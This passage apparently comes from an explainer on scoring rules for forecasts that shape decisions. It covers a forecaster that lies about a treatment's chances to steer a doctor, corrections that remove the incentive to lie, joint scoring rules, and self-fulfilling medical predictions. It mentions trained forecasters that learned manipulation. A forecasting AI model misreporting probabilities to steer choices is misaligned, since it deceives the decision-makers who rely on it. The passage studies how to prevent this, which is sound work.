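The forecaster understates treatment A's chances and so steers the doctor to the treatment whose result is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie, because the doctor never uses A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general prevent manipulation, even if every action always has some chance of being chosen.

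Several other payments can remove the incentive to lie in this example:

- **Random choice.** The doctor uses the treatment with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and divides each penalty by the probability of the choice. On average, the forecaster then pays the full penalty for both forecasts, which is 0.44 for the honest pair and 0.53 for the false pair. One patient in ten gets the treatment that looks worse.
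- **A share in the result.** The forecaster earns 1 if the treatment works, so honest forecasts earn 0.5 on average and the false ones 0.25. The forecaster could still claim that A works 90% of the time, since the doctor would choose A anyway. A small bonus for accuracy corrects this, as long as it is never worth more than the difference between the treatments.
- **A correction for unpredictability.** The doctor estimates how unpredictable the results were and subtracts that from the penalty, so a more predictable treatment no longer earns the forecaster anything.

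The last method needs repeated results. If p̂ is the share of successes in n cases, the corrected penalty for a forecast p is

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1)

On average, this equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. In the earlier example with q = 0.2 + 0.4p, the average penalty would be 0 for the honest report of 1/3 and 0.04 for the report of 0. The method cannot be used for a one-off event such as an election. It also does not penalise the false forecast for treatment A if the doctor never uses A, although the forecaster no longer gains from it.

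In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) makes forecasters compete, so that one gains only what another loses. This removes their incentive to influence the decision-maker's choice and lets the decision-maker identify their preferred action. In experiments in a simple environment, training forecasters this way made them more accurate and could eliminate manipulation they had already learned.

### Accurate forecasts and good outcomes

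A forecast can prove accurate because people's response to it causes the harm it predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict whether a patient will die. If a prediction of high risk leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction looks correct. The paper contrasts these with models that predict whether a discharged patient will return to hospital. A prediction of high risk may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient well, so the prediction looks wrong even though it led to the outcome the hospital wanted.

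Scoring for accuracy does not distinguish between these cases. In the example with q = 0.2 + 0.4p, the paid expert reports 0, which makes the event as unlikely as possible. This is desirable if the event is a bank run, but not if it is a student graduating. The self-confirming forecast of 1/3 does not give the best outcome in either case.

A forecaster could instead choose a forecast for its effects. Perdomo notes that the error function can be replaced with one that rewards a desired outcome. The forecaster would then report 0 to prevent bank runs and 1 to encourage graduation, and both reports would be false. The basic theory assumes that people always react to a given forecast in the same way, however often earlier forecasts have misled them. In practice they would probably learn to discount such reports, and the forecaster would lose its influence.

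Fybish and Susnjak report a similar worry from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who criticises both of the usual attitudes to forecasts that influence behaviour. Welcoming this influence may let values shape a model in ways that undermine its credibility, while always correcting for it may give up benefits.

Conditional forecasts reduce the conflict, because the forecaster can predict the outcome of each action and leave the choice to someone else. A doctor who saw separate forecasts of survival with and without treatment would not mistake the effect of withdrawing treatment for an effect of the patient's condition. But if doctors always withdraw treatment from patients with a certain diagnosis, no one can learn from the data how many of them would have survived with treatment.
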